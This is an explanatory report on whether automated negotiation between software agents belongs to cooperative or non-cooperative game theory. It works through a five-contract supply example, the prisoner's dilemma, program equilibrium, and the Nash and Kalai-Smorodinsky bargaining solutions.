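# Automated negotiation between cooperative and non-cooperative game theory

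## What automated negotiation is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Automated negotiation is the study and design of software agents that exchange offers to reach an agreement, each serving the interests of one party, such as a person or a company. An agent is a program that acts on its own within some environment to meet the objectives its designers gave it. One agent might bargain over the price of a used car, another over the volume, delivery date and penalty clauses of a supply contract. The field developed in computer science, among researchers who study systems of many interacting programs, but bargaining is a much older topic. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, date the first game-theoretic work on it to before the digital computer.

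Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It has two branches. Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements and studies which agreements or divisions result. Non-cooperative game theory lists each player's possible moves and studies what each would choose individually. A negotiating agent seems to fit both branches, because it tries to reach a joint agreement that binds everyone who accepts it, but does so only for its own party's gain and would take a better deal at the other side's expense. In practice, researchers model the exchange of offers as a non-cooperative game, and they usually treat automated negotiation as a field of its own.

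### What counts as a negotiation

In this report, a negotiation is a situation in which several agents can communicate and have a choice among options, each agent has its own preferences over those options, and each is autonomous, meaning that no other agent can decide for it.

The most important parts of this definition are preferences and autonomy. If all the agents ranked the options alike, they would only have to find the best one, which is a problem of search or planning. If one agent could command the others, it would pick its own favourite. Autonomy also makes offers necessary because, as Jennings and colleagues observe, an agent that cannot order another to act has to convince it. It does so by making proposals, trading one thing for another and offering concessions.

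Some researchers have used the word more broadly. Jennings and colleagues include talks between agents that share a goal and only need to coordinate. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, found two uses in the research of their time. Some researchers meant a way of assigning tasks and resources within a system, and others meant bargaining among agents that serve "truly distinct parties". If one company owns all the robots in a warehouse and they swap delivery jobs by exchanging messages, the company could replace the exchange with a central schedule and lose nothing it cares about. A buyer and a supplier have no common owner who could do this. The five conditions fit the buyer and the supplier, and their kind of negotiation raises the puzzle about the two branches.

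A negotiating program therefore serves one party and treats the others as black boxes. Its designer can write any rule for choosing offers, but can't see the other side's code and usually doesn't know what the other side wants. The program has to rely on what it can observe, mainly the offers it receives. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests language models as price negotiators under these conditions. The model plays a buyer or a seller against a simulated counterpart that has a private limit on the price it will accept, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The model can't see these settings and has to infer them from the counterpart's prices and messages.

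The person who writes the rules of the exchange, such as a marketplace operator, may instead care about how well all the parties do together. Jennings and colleagues therefore separate the problem of choosing rules under which negotiations tend to go well from the problem of choosing how one agent should act under existing rules. Most of the terms below apply to both problems, though some describe facts that only an outsider could check.

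### Offers, utilities and five contracts

An offer is a possible outcome that an agent can propose, accept or reject. It can be a single number, such as a price, but more often it covers several issues. Jennings and colleagues describe the possible agreements as a space with one dimension for each issue, so an offer is a point in that space and a negotiation is a search for a point that everyone can accept. A car salesman who includes a year's free insurance adds a dimension to the space, which may make a deal possible where none was before.

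To compare offers, a program needs a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes its party likes better. (When people in the field write that an agent "prefers" one offer to another, they mean only that its utility function gives that offer the higher number.) For offers with several issues, the usual choice is a weighted sum. In the notation of *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), an offer $\omega=(v_1,\ldots,v_m)$ fixes a value $v_j$ for each of $m$ issues, and its utility to participant $x$ is

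$$U_x(\omega)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{j,x}\,V_{j,x}(v_j).$$

Here $V_{j,x}$ is the participant's score, between 0 and 1, for the value of issue $j$, and the weight $w_{j,x}$ is the importance of that issue to the participant. The weights add up to 1. If a buyer puts a weight of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on delivery, and scores an offer at 0.5 on price and 1 on delivery, the offer's utility to the buyer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

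All this assumes that the party can supply the numbers. Jennings and colleagues doubt that people often can. They argue that someone buying a particular CD can easily state a wish to pay as little as possible, but that people struggle to state consistent preferences over many issues at once. The theory of negotiation mostly assumes that an agent knows the utilities it uses.

An example illustrates the remaining terms. A buyer (agent 1) and a supplier (agent 2) each send a program to negotiate a supply contract, and only five contracts are possible.

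| Outcome | Utility to the buyer | Utility to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 11 | 3 |
| Contract B | 7 | 6 |
| Contract C | 4 | 8 |
| Contract D | 2 | 9 |
| Contract E | 5 | 5 |
| No agreement | 3 | 1 |

The two columns use separate scales, so the numbers can be compared only within a column. Contract B scores 7 for the buyer and 6 for the supplier, but this does not mean that the buyer is happier with it than the supplier is. The buyer ranks the contracts A, B, E, C, D, and the supplier ranks them D, C, B, E, A.

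The last row of the table holds the reservation values. A reservation value is the utility an agent receives if the negotiation ends without agreement. The buyer's 3 might come from a second supplier with worse terms, and the supplier's 1 from selling the goods off cheaply elsewhere. An offer is individually rational if it gives every agent at least its reservation value. Contract D fails, because it gives the buyer 2 and the buyer can have 3 by walking away. The other four contracts pass for both sides. (Jennings and colleagues apply the same term to a whole set of rules, when following those rules is in the interest of everyone who takes part. The meaning for a single offer is the more useful one in what follows, and it is the one in *TERMS-Bench*, where the reservation value is a hard limit on the deals a model may make.)

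Agreement is not always possible. If the buyer's reservation value rises to 8 and the supplier's to 4, the buyer can accept only A, while the supplier can accept anything except A. No contract is then acceptable to both, however skillfully they negotiate.

With the original reservation values, four contracts survive, but E is a poor choice. Contract B gives the buyer 7 and the supplier 6, while E gives each of them 5. B is better for both, so it is said to dominate E. An offer is Pareto-optimal if no other offer would make one agent better off without making another worse off. E is therefore not Pareto-optimal. A, B and C are, because any move among them helps one side and hurts the other, and no other contract improves on any of them for both.

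Pareto optimality and individual rationality are independent tests. Contract D is Pareto-optimal, because every alternative gives the supplier less than 9, but it is not individually rational, so the buyer should never sign it. Contract E is individually rational but not Pareto-optimal. Each program can check an offer against its own reservation value using only its own column, whereas the Pareto test requires both columns. A buyer's program that aims for a utility of about 5 might well propose E, and the supplier's program might accept it, because neither program has the information to detect that B would be better for both.

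Once D and E are ruled out, A, B and C remain. Both sides prefer any of these three to no deal, but they disagree about which is best. The buyer ranks them A, B, C and the supplier C, B, A, so their interests are exactly opposed when choosing among them.

### The exchange of offers

A protocol is the set of rules for who may propose or accept what, at which point, and when an agreement becomes binding. An agreement is an offer that every required party has accepted, and it binds all of them from then on. Jennings and colleagues suggest that the simplest negotiation may be the Dutch auction, in which an auctioneer calls out lower and lower prices until someone accepts one, and silence counts as refusal. More elaborate protocols let an agent criticise part of an offer ("the price is fine, but the delivery date is too late") or support its own offer with a threat, a promise of reward or some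 other argument.

The standard protocol for two-party negotiation is alternating offers, in which agents take turns to accept the last offer or propose another. Its best-known source in economics is *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), in which two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, they swap roles and continue bargaining. The rules set no deadline, but the players have a reason to agree because each period of delay reduces the value of what they eventually get, either by a fixed amount or by a fixed proportion.

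Researchers in automated negotiation usually keep the turn-taking but change the setting. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, offers cover several issues, each side's preferences are private, and there is a deadline, a time or number of rounds after which the negotiation ends. If the deadline passes without an acceptance, each agent receives its reservation value. Some versions add further restrictions, such as the *TERMS-Bench* requirement of monotonic concession, which means that a seller may not raise an earlier price and a buyer may not lower an earlier bid.

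Suppose the buyer and the supplier use the plain version, with a deadline after six turns. The buyer's program opens with A. A is the worst contract on the list for the supplier, so its program answers with D. The buyer does better with no deal than with D, so its program rejects D and proposes B. The supplier's program can now accept B, which is worth 6 to the supplier, or propose C, which is worth 8. If it proposes C, the buyer's program may refuse and the turns may run out, leaving the supplier with 1. The size of that risk depends on how the buyer's program will respond, which is uncertain. The protocol does little to reduce this uncertainty, because a rejection comes with no reason. The rejection of D, for example, did not reveal that D was below the buyer's reservation value, or by how much.

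A strategy is a complete plan for playing under a protocol. It specifies what the agent will do in every possible situation, given its own utilities, the time left and the offers so far. A crude strategy is "propose and accept only A". Another strategy is "start with my best contract, move one step down my ranking at each turn, and accept any offer at least as good as the one I was about to make". Designers once wrote all strategies by hand and compared them in competitions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) replaces the hand-written strategies with agents built on large language models.

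How well a strategy does depends on the other side's strategy, and the basic tool for analysing this is the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Suppose the buyer's program proposes and accepts only A, and the supplier's program proposes and accepts only C. The six turns run out without a deal, so the buyer gets 3 and the supplier gets 1. This pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because the buyer could have got 4 by accepting C. Now suppose both programs propose and accept only E, so they sign E and get 5 each. This pair is an equilibrium, because a side that changed its strategy could still only get E or no deal, which is worse. Both sides would be better off with B, so a stable outcome can still waste value for both owners.

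The buyer and the supplier choose their strategies separately, as in non-cooperative game theory, but the contract they reach binds them both, as in cooperative game theory. So which branch does automated negotiation belong to? And if cooperative game theory studies binding agreements among self-interested players, why do the people who build programs to reach such agreements have a separate literature?

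## What makes a game cooperative, and which side negotiation falls on

Whether automated negotiation belongs to cooperative or non-cooperative game theory depends on what makes a game cooperative, and game theorists have used three criteria. The first is whether the players can talk to each other. The second is whether anything enforces their agreements. The third is whether the mathematical model starts from each player's own moves or from the possible agreements, leaving the moves out. Negotiation is not classified the same way under all three criteria, but many other games are, so authors tend to treat the criteria as one.

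### How the distinction arose

Game theory began as two separate theories in one book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. One theory dealt with two players whose interests are strictly opposed. The other dealt with any number of players who can form coalitions, which are groups that act together under a binding agreement, and pay each other for joining. According to Van Damme's encyclopedia article *Non-Cooperative Games* (2014), the book gave coalitions so much room because von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that the choice of an ally becomes crucial once a game has more than two players, and that payments between allies hold an alliance together. They therefore treated the two-player game of pure conflict as the exception and assumed that in all other games some mechanism would enforce coalitions and contracts.

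John Nash introduced the distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games in his doctoral thesis of 1950. Nash (1951), in the paper *Non-Cooperative Games*, applied the first name to the coalition theory and the second to his own, which generalised the theory of two-player conflict to any number of players with any mixture of common and opposed interests. A non-cooperative game in his sense consists of a list of $n$ players, a set of strategies for each player $i$, and a payoff function $u_i(s_1,\ldots,s_n)$ that gives player $i$'s utility for every combination of strategies. The combination $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every other strategy $s_i$ that the player could use,

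$$u_i(s^*)\;\ge\;u_i(s_i,\,s^*_{-i}),$$

where $s^*_{-i}$ stands for the equilibrium strategies of everyone except $i$. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their strategies.

A cooperative game instead has, for every coalition $S$, a set $V(S)$ of the combinations of utility that the members of $S$ can secure by agreeing among themselves. The buyer alone can secure 3, and the supplier alone can secure 1. Together they can secure any of the pairs (11, 3), (7, 6), (4, 8), (2, 9) and (5, 5), or (3, 1) if they sign nothing. The cooperative game does not include the six turns or the two programs.

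Von Neumann and Morgenstern had used a simpler form, in which each coalition has a single sum to divide among its members. That form works only if players can transfer utility to one another like money. Nash considered this assumption unnecessarily restrictive and doubted the need to compare one player's utility with another's. The simpler form would not fit the supply negotiation, because the two columns use separate scales.

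### Three criteria

In Nash's 1951 paper, the players of a non-cooperative game act "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". The players of a cooperative game may communicate and form coalitions, which an umpire enforces. Because these definitions combine communication with enforcement, neither covers games in which the players can talk but have no umpire, or have an umpire but cannot talk.

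The ban on communication is also hard to square with the last page of the same paper, where Nash proposes to study a cooperative game by treating the steps of the negotiation as moves in a larger non-cooperative game. The players of that larger game obviously communicate. The ban is probably best read as applying only to communication outside the rules of the game, so that a message can still be a move.

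John Harsanyi distinguished cooperative from non-cooperative games by enforcement alone. He called a game cooperative if the players' commitments, including agreements, promises and threats, are fully binding and enforceable. Van Damme's account is similar. In cooperative theory, the players can negotiate freely, and a costless external mechanism can enforce what they agree. Non-cooperative theory has no such external mechanism, so theorists concentrate on self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps because it would not gain by breaking them. Van Damme adds a qualification that matters for negotiation, which is that a contract can still bind the players of a non-cooperative game, but only if the formal rules of the game explicitly provide for it.

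The third criterion comes from Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (1994). They sort models by their primitives, the things a theorist specifies at the start and does not derive. The primitives are the possible actions of individual players in one type of model and the possible joint actions of groups in the other. Osborne and Rubinstein report that people sometimes call the first type non-cooperative and the second cooperative, and they remark that these names express the difference badly. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) combines this criterion with enforcement. It defines cooperative theory as starting from a set of potential *binding* agreements and the players' preferences over them, and non-cooperative theory as starting from the players' strategy sets.

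Researchers in automated negotiation tend to use the third criterion. In lecture slides on bargaining, Gatti (2010) distinguishes the two approaches by whether they specify the negotiation process, without reference to talk or enforcement. Cooperative approaches predict the agreement that two agents will reach without specifying the process, while non-cooperative approaches model bargaining as a fully specified game.

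Whether two companies can communicate and have a court to enforce their agreements depends on their situation, regardless of how a theorist models it. The theorist can, however, choose the model's primitives. One article can model the companies' negotiation as a list of possible contracts, while another models the same negotiation as a sequence of offers.

These are easier to keep apart if we picture communication as a layer on top of a game. In the supply negotiation, the underlying game consists of what the two companies eventually do. The supplier ships on time or late, and the buyer pays or withholds payment. In the communication layer, their programs exchange proposals about those actions, and each contract on the list is a combination of them. If contracts bind, signing one leaves only the promised actions available in the underlying game. If they don't, the underlying game is unchanged,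 and the messages can matter only by changing what each company expects the other to do.

### Shared goals and friendly manners

Van Damme calls the terminology misleading because "cooperative" suggests players who want to help each other. Players in both branches of game theory want as much utility for themselves as possible, so van Damme locates the difference in what they may do. A player in a cooperative game joins a coalition because joining increases its utility, and leaves for a better one if the rules allow it.

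Agents that do share an objective belong to a different subject, distributed optimisation. There, several programs set variables to maximise a single objective, and each program holds only part of the data or controls only some of the variables. The warehouse robots that swap delivery jobs for one owner are an example. Their messages may look just like offers, but an agent in such a system gives up its own advantage whenever doing so raises the total.

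Suppose one company bought both the buyer and the supplier and measured both columns of the table in the same currency. The totals for contracts A to E would be 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10. The supplier's program should then propose A at once, even though A is the worst of the five for the supplier. An independent supplier's program would never open with A. The two programs differ only in what they maximise, and an observer who saw only the messages might need some time to notice the difference.

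Whether negotiators bargain in a cooperative manner is separate from whether the game is cooperative. Negotiators can be open about their priorities, make early concessions and look for trades that help both sides, or they can hide their priorities and wait for the other side to give way. Both are strategies within a game. The conciliatory and aggressive counterparts in *TERMS-Bench* play under the same protocol, with the same deadline and the same rule about when a deal binds, so none of the three criteria distinguishes them. A purely selfish party can benefit from either manner. If the buyer's program proposes B early because it expects the supplier to accept, it may be doing the best it can for the buyer.

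### One game under five sets of rules

The prisoner's dilemma shows how far the criteria can diverge. In one version, two traders exchange sealed boxes by post. Each can fill its box (cooperate) or send it empty (defect), and neither sees the other's box until it has sent its own. Each trader starts with a utility of 2. Receiving a full box adds 8 to a trader's utility, and filling one subtracts 2.

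| | Trader 2 cooperates | Trader 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trader 1 cooperates** | (8, 8) | (0, 10) |
| **Trader 1 defects** | (10, 0) | (2, 2) |

The first number in each pair is trader 1's utility. A trader who sends an empty box saves 2 whatever the other does, so each does better by defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each trader 2 when each could have had 8.

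Now suppose the traders talk by phone before they pack, and each promises to send a full box. Sending an empty box still saves each trader 2, and the other can't react in time, so neither has a reason to keep the promise. The only equilibrium outcome is still (2, 2).

Talk can help even without enforcement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a game in which two people each pick a positive integer and both win an award if they pick the same one. Without a phone, most people choose 1 because it is the smallest. With a phone, they could agree on 7 or 4,000. Unlike the traders' agreement, this one would enforce itself, because neither person would have any reason to break it.

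Suppose instead that the traders can sign an enforceable contract to send full boxes. The contract takes effect only if both sign, and a court then fines any trader who sends an empty box. If the fine is more than 2, it exceeds the saving from sending an empty box, so each trader does better by sending a full one.

A theorist can model this in two ways. In a cooperative model, the theorist lists the four pairs in the table as possible agreements, with (2, 2) as the result of not agreeing. The pairs (0, 10) and (10, 0) each give one trader less than 2, so neither is individually rational, and (8, 8) is the only agreement that improves on (2, 2). (This assumes that a contract must name one definite pair of actions. Contracts that call for a lottery would add possibilities.) In a non-cooperative model, the theorist adds "sign" and "don't sign" to each trader's moves and subtracts the fine from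 the payoffs. If the other trader signs, signing gives 8 and refusing gives 2. If the other refuses, both choices give 2. Signing therefore never does worse and sometimes does better, and both traders signing and sending full boxes is an equilibrium. The traders face the same court in both models, which differ only on the third criterion.

**Endless repetition.** Take the court away and let the traders exchange boxes every month without end. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next month counts for today. Each trader uses the following strategy: send full boxes until someone sends an empty one, and then send empty boxes forever. If both keep to this, each receives 8 a month, which is worth $8/(1-\delta)$ in total. A trader who cheats in the first month receives 10 once and then 2 in every later month. Cheating does not pay if

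$$\frac{8}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;10+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta\ge 0.25$. With $\delta=0.5$, honesty is worth 16 and cheating 12. With $\delta=0.2$, honesty is worth 10 and cheating 10.5, so the agreement collapses.

The threat of permanent defection is also credible. Once someone has cheated, each trader's best reply to a partner who sends empty boxes is to send empty boxes too, so neither gains by abandoning the punishment. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward. Sending empty boxes from the start is another such equilibrium. The argument for cooperation fails if both traders know which month is the last. If it is the twelfth, neither has future trade to protect in that month, so both cheat. Since they will cheat in the twelfth month whatever happens, they have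 no reason to cooperate in the eleventh either, and so on back to the first.

The economist Thomas Schelling saw this kind of enforcement in business and politics well before anyone had worked out the mathematics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts his 1956 view that many agreements hold only because each side values the future agreements it would lose by cheating. Schelling also suggested that people who will never meet again can create such a future by dividing one large bargain into consecutive parts. For example, a supplier paid in ten instalments for ten deliveries stands to lose the remaining instalments if it cheats before the end.

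**Programs that read each other.** In the last variant, the traders never meet and exchange boxes only once. Each submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and decides whether to fill the box. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither trader can gain by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, each program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both traders submit this program, each gets 8. A trader who submits anything else gets at most 2, because the other program defects.

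But one extra space in either text makes both programs defect. Two later designs avoid this problem. In one, the program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then the statement is provable. It applies to the statement "both programs cooperate" because a proof of that statement would cause both programs to cooperate.

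The other design cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, giving it its own code as input, and copies the result. Two copies of this program keep calling each other until one cooperates at random, and all the earlier calls then copy that result. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ this takes ten calls on average. A trader who submits a program that always defects receives 10 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise, which averages 2.8, far below the 8 from mutual cooperation.

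Reading code is one way to make a commitment depend on someone else's commitment. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* studies another, in which players voluntarily make conditional commitments before a game begins. The paper first has to define these commitments without circularity, because if both players say "I will if you will," each waits for the other.

| Rules | Can the traders talk? | What holds them to cooperation? | Can both get 8 in equilibrium? |
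|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | No | Nothing | No |
| Phone call | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Contract | Yes | A court | Yes |
| Endless repetition | Not necessarily | The value of later exchanges | Yes, if $\delta\ge0.25$ |
| Programs that read code | Not necessarily | The other program's reaction | Yes |

The last column doesn't match any of the criteria. Players in a non-cooperative game can end up cooperating, and players who can talk can still cheat each other. Under Nash's 1951 wording, the game with the phone call is neither cooperative nor non-cooperative. Under Harsanyi's criterion it is clearly non-cooperative, which seems the better verdict because the call doesn't change what the traders will do. The contract is the clearest cooperative case. The programs are harder to classify because no court is involved, but a trader can't withdraw a submitted program, and the rules guarantee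 that the other program reads its true code. Perhaps the most natural description is a non-cooperative game whose rules include a commitment device, in line with van Damme's qualification.

### Is negotiation part of cooperative game theory?

With these distinctions in place, the case for putting automated negotiation under cooperative game theory has four premises:

1. Each negotiating agent acts only for the gain of its own party.
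2. The agents try to reach a joint agreement.
3. The agreement binds everyone who has accepted it.
4. Cooperative game theory is the study of binding agreements among self-interested players.

If all four premises are true, automated negotiation looks like a subfield of cooperative game theory. Premises 1 to 3 follow from what automated negotiation is. Premise 1 excludes distributed optimisation, and premise 3 excludes the phone call. Premise 4 is the most open to challenge. It is right about the subject matter, but a branch of theory also has a method, and cooperative theorists mostly ask which agreement the players will or should reach. They say little about how the players reach it, which is most of what the designer of a negotiating program has to work out.

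The argument on the other side begins with the protocol:

1. Under the protocol, an agent can propose an offer, accept one or reject one.
2. Each agent chooses these moves individually, and no earlier agreement obliges it to make or accept any particular offer.
3. The moves of all the agents together determine the outcome, and so determine each agent's utility.
4. A set of players with individual strategies and payoffs is a non-cooperative game.

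The negotiation is therefore itself a non-cooperative game. Nash recommended modelling it this way in 1951, and Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already described this approach alongside a second one, which derives the agreement from general properties that a solution should have. Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, hold that *any* cooperative game can be remodelled as a non-cooperative bargaining game.

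That last claim supports the second argument less than it may seem to, because if every cooperative game has a non-cooperative model, having one doesn't set negotiation apart from the rest of cooperative theory. The second argument shows that a theorist can treat negotiation as a non-cooperative game, but not that the theorist must, or that negotiation falls outside cooperative theory.

Both arguments can be sound, because they are about different stages of the same negotiation. While the two programs exchange offers, nothing binds either of them. The supplier's program can reject B on one turn and propose B itself on the next, and under the plain protocol the buyer's program can offer B and then go back to A. Once one side accepts B, the supplier can't reopen the price and the buyer can't switch to A.

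The non-cooperative model of negotiation presupposes the same enforcement as the cooperative one. The enforcement comes from the protocol's rule that when an agent accepts an offer, the negotiation ends and each side receives its utility from that offer. This rule serves the same function as Nash's umpire. If the supplier could sign B and then ship late without penalty, the buyer could not count on receiving the 7 in its column, and the table of five contracts would describe the wrong game.

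The claim that nothing binds the agents *during* the bargaining is an assumption, and real negotiators try to bind themselves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises Schelling's examples: a general who burns the bridges behind the army, a firm that sends a manager with limited powers to negotiate, and a politician who makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Each gives up options to extract a concession. If the buyer could irrevocably bind itself to sign only A, and the supplier knew this, the supplier would sign A, because 3 is better than 1. If the supplier had meanwhile bound itself to sign only C, there would be no deal.

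Harsanyi's definition of a cooperative game covers threats of this kind, since it makes every commitment enforceable. In the usual setting of automated negotiation, only accepted offers are enforceable. A company that can't alter its program during a negotiation has, in a sense, committed itself, since a program that accepts only A will refuse everything else. But the other side can't read the code and sees only a refusal, which might come from a fixed rule or from a bluff, so the commitment influences it much less than it would in a program equilibrium.

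Most of the disagreement is therefore about models. Someone who calls negotiation cooperative is usually applying the enforcement criterion to the situation, and someone who calls it non-cooperative is usually applying the third criterion to the model, so the two claims don't contradict each other. The remaining factual question is whether anything would enforce a given agreement. For a supply contract between two companies in the same country, the answer is probably yes. For a promise that no court could check, it may be no, and then the talks are closer to the traders' phone call, whatever protocol the programs follow.

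Game theorists also disagree about whether one kind of model is more fundamental. According to van Damme, Nash thought non-cooperative models were more fundamental, because it should always be possible to write coalition talks as formal moves. Van Damme accepts that this is possible but warns that the result may be too complicated to analyse, and that attention to detail may obscure the general pattern. Osborne and Rubinstein consider neither kind more basic than the other.

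The supply negotiation gives some support to Osborne and Rubinstein. In a single-turn version, one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. If the buyer makes the offer, it can propose A, and the supplier does better to accept 3 than to end up with 1. If the supplier makes the offer, it can propose C, and the buyer does better to accept 4 than to end up with 3. The non-cooperative model distinguishes these two cases, but only because the theorist has specified who makes the offer. The cooperative model can't distinguish them because it is the same list of utility pairs in both, but a theorist can use it without knowing who speaks first, how many turns there are or what protocol the parties will follow.

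## What cooperative theory says about a two-party agreement

In the supply negotiation, only contracts A, B and C are both individually rational and Pareto optimal. According to *Scientific Approaches and Techniques for Negotiation* (Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré, 2000), von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that theory could not narrow the choice any further.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) sought a single outcome that would determine how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each person. He derived it without describing how the two people bargain.

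### The axiomatic method

In the method described in Osborne's lecture slides (2018), the theorist specifies a bargaining problem by its possible agreements, the outcome if the players disagree, and the players' preferences. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an outcome for every such problem. The theorist then lists axioms, which are properties a reasonable rule should have, and looks for all the rules that satisfy them. Nash explained in his 1953 paper on cooperative games that with enough axioms only one rule remains.

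The rule has to cover every bargaining problem because some axioms relate its outcome in one negotiation to its outcome in another, and these axioms can't be tested on the supply contract alone.

In Nash's 1950 model of an idealised negotiation, both people are highly rational, can accurately compare their own desires, have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences. Neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so neither can threaten to do damage if the talks fail.

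He also assumed that the feasible set, the set of utility pairs that the two can reach, is bounded and includes its own edge, so that a best point exists, and that it is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Five separate contracts don't form a convex set, but if the companies may agree to toss a coin between A and B, the buyer expects 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 7 = 9 and the supplier expects 4.5, which is the point halfway between the two contracts. Other odds give the other points on the line. As *Barganing solutions* (2026) notes, this relies on expected utility: each side must value a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

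### Nash's axioms and the product they lead to

Theorists usually state four axioms. Nash listed three as assumptions about the solution, and the fourth, about scales, follows from his definition of utility.

1. **Pareto optimality.** The rule never picks an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both.
2. **Symmetry.** If swapping the two agents leaves the bargaining problem unchanged, both agents gain the same amount.
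3. **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement the rule picks.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the rule picks an outcome from a large set, and some of the other outcomes then become unavailable, it still picks the same outcome.

Let $F$ be the feasible set and $(d_1,d_2)$ the reservation values. Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms on the problems he considered. It picks the pair $(u_1,u_2)$ that solves

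$$\max_{(u_1,u_2)\in F}\;(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2),\qquad u_1\ge d_1,\;u_2\ge d_2.$$

This outcome is the Nash bargaining solution. (It is unrelated to the Nash equilibrium, apart from its inventor.) For the four individually rational contracts, the calculation is short:

| Contract | Buyer's gain over 3 | Supplier's gain over 1 | Product | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 20 | 9 |
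| C | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Contract B has the largest product. If the companies may use lotteries, they can get a slightly larger product by signing A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Their expected gains are then 5.33 and 4, whose product is about 21.3. This lottery is the Nash solution of the convex version.

We can use the same numbers to see why the axioms lead to the product of the gains. Scale invariance lets us measure each side's gain in any unit, so we can divide the buyer's gains by 5.33 and the supplier's by 4. The lottery then moves to the point (1, 1), A to (1.5, 0.5), B to (0.75, 1.25) and C to about (0.19, 1.75). The two coordinates add up to 2 for both A and B, and to less than 2 for every other contract.

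After this rescaling, no feasible point can have a sum above 2. Suppose a feasible point $(1+a,\,1+b)$ did, so that $a+b>0$. By convexity, the companies could also reach $(1+\varepsilon a,\,1+\varepsilon b)$ for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The product there is $1+\varepsilon(a+b)+\varepsilon^2ab$, which exceeds 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. This is impossible because (1, 1) is the point with the largest product.

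Nash then enclosed the feasible set in a large square that is symmetric between the two agents and has one side along the line $u_1+u_2=2$. If every point in the square were feasible, the rule would have to pick (1, 1), because symmetry requires equal gains and Pareto optimality requires a point on that side. The real feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so independence requires the same choice there. In the original units, this point is the lottery between A and B.

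Nash's example is a swap between two people, Bill and Jack, who have nine small goods between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so handing it over lowers the total gain from 18 to 17. It still raises the product, which would be 56 (14 times 4) if Bill kept the ball. If Bill and Jack could pay each other, and each valued money in proportion to its amount, they would choose a swap with the largest total gain and use a payment to make their profits equal.

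A theorist who thinks one side has the stronger position can drop the symmetry axiom. Gerding and colleagues give the resulting formula, which raises the first gain to a power $\alpha$ and the second to a power $\beta$ before multiplying. Among the listed contracts, the choice moves from B to A once the buyer's power is about 1.32 times the supplier's, while the supplier would need more than four times the buyer's power to get C. The axioms don't determine the powers. Gerding and colleagues suggest the powers might reflect two companies' market positions but not their bargaining skill, since the theory already assumes that both sides are perfectly rational.

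### The dispute over independence

Most of the controversy has been about the fourth axiom. Critics object that an agent can get less under Nash's solution when the feasible set grows. For example, let both reservation values be 0, and let the feasible set be the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). Now replace that corner with (1, 0.7). The new region contains the old one, and its largest product is at the new corner, so agent 1's payoff rises to 1 while agent 2's falls to 0.7.

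Agent 2 has lost 0.05 even though its opportunities have improved. When agent 1 gets 0.75, for example, agent 2 could previously get at most 0.75 and can now get 0.775. Agent 2's maximum has also risen at every other level for agent 1 strictly between 0 and 1. The loss doesn't violate independence, because (1, 0.7) was not available in the smaller region.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps the first three axioms and replaces independence with monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set changes so that agent 1's best possible utility stays the same, while for every utility level agent 1 might get, agent 2's best possible utility is at least as high as before. Monotonicity then requires that agent 2 get no less than before, and likewise with the agents swapped. Again, only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the last feasible point on the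 line that runs from the reservation values to the point where each agent would have the most it could get in any individually rational agreement. Each agent therefore receives the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

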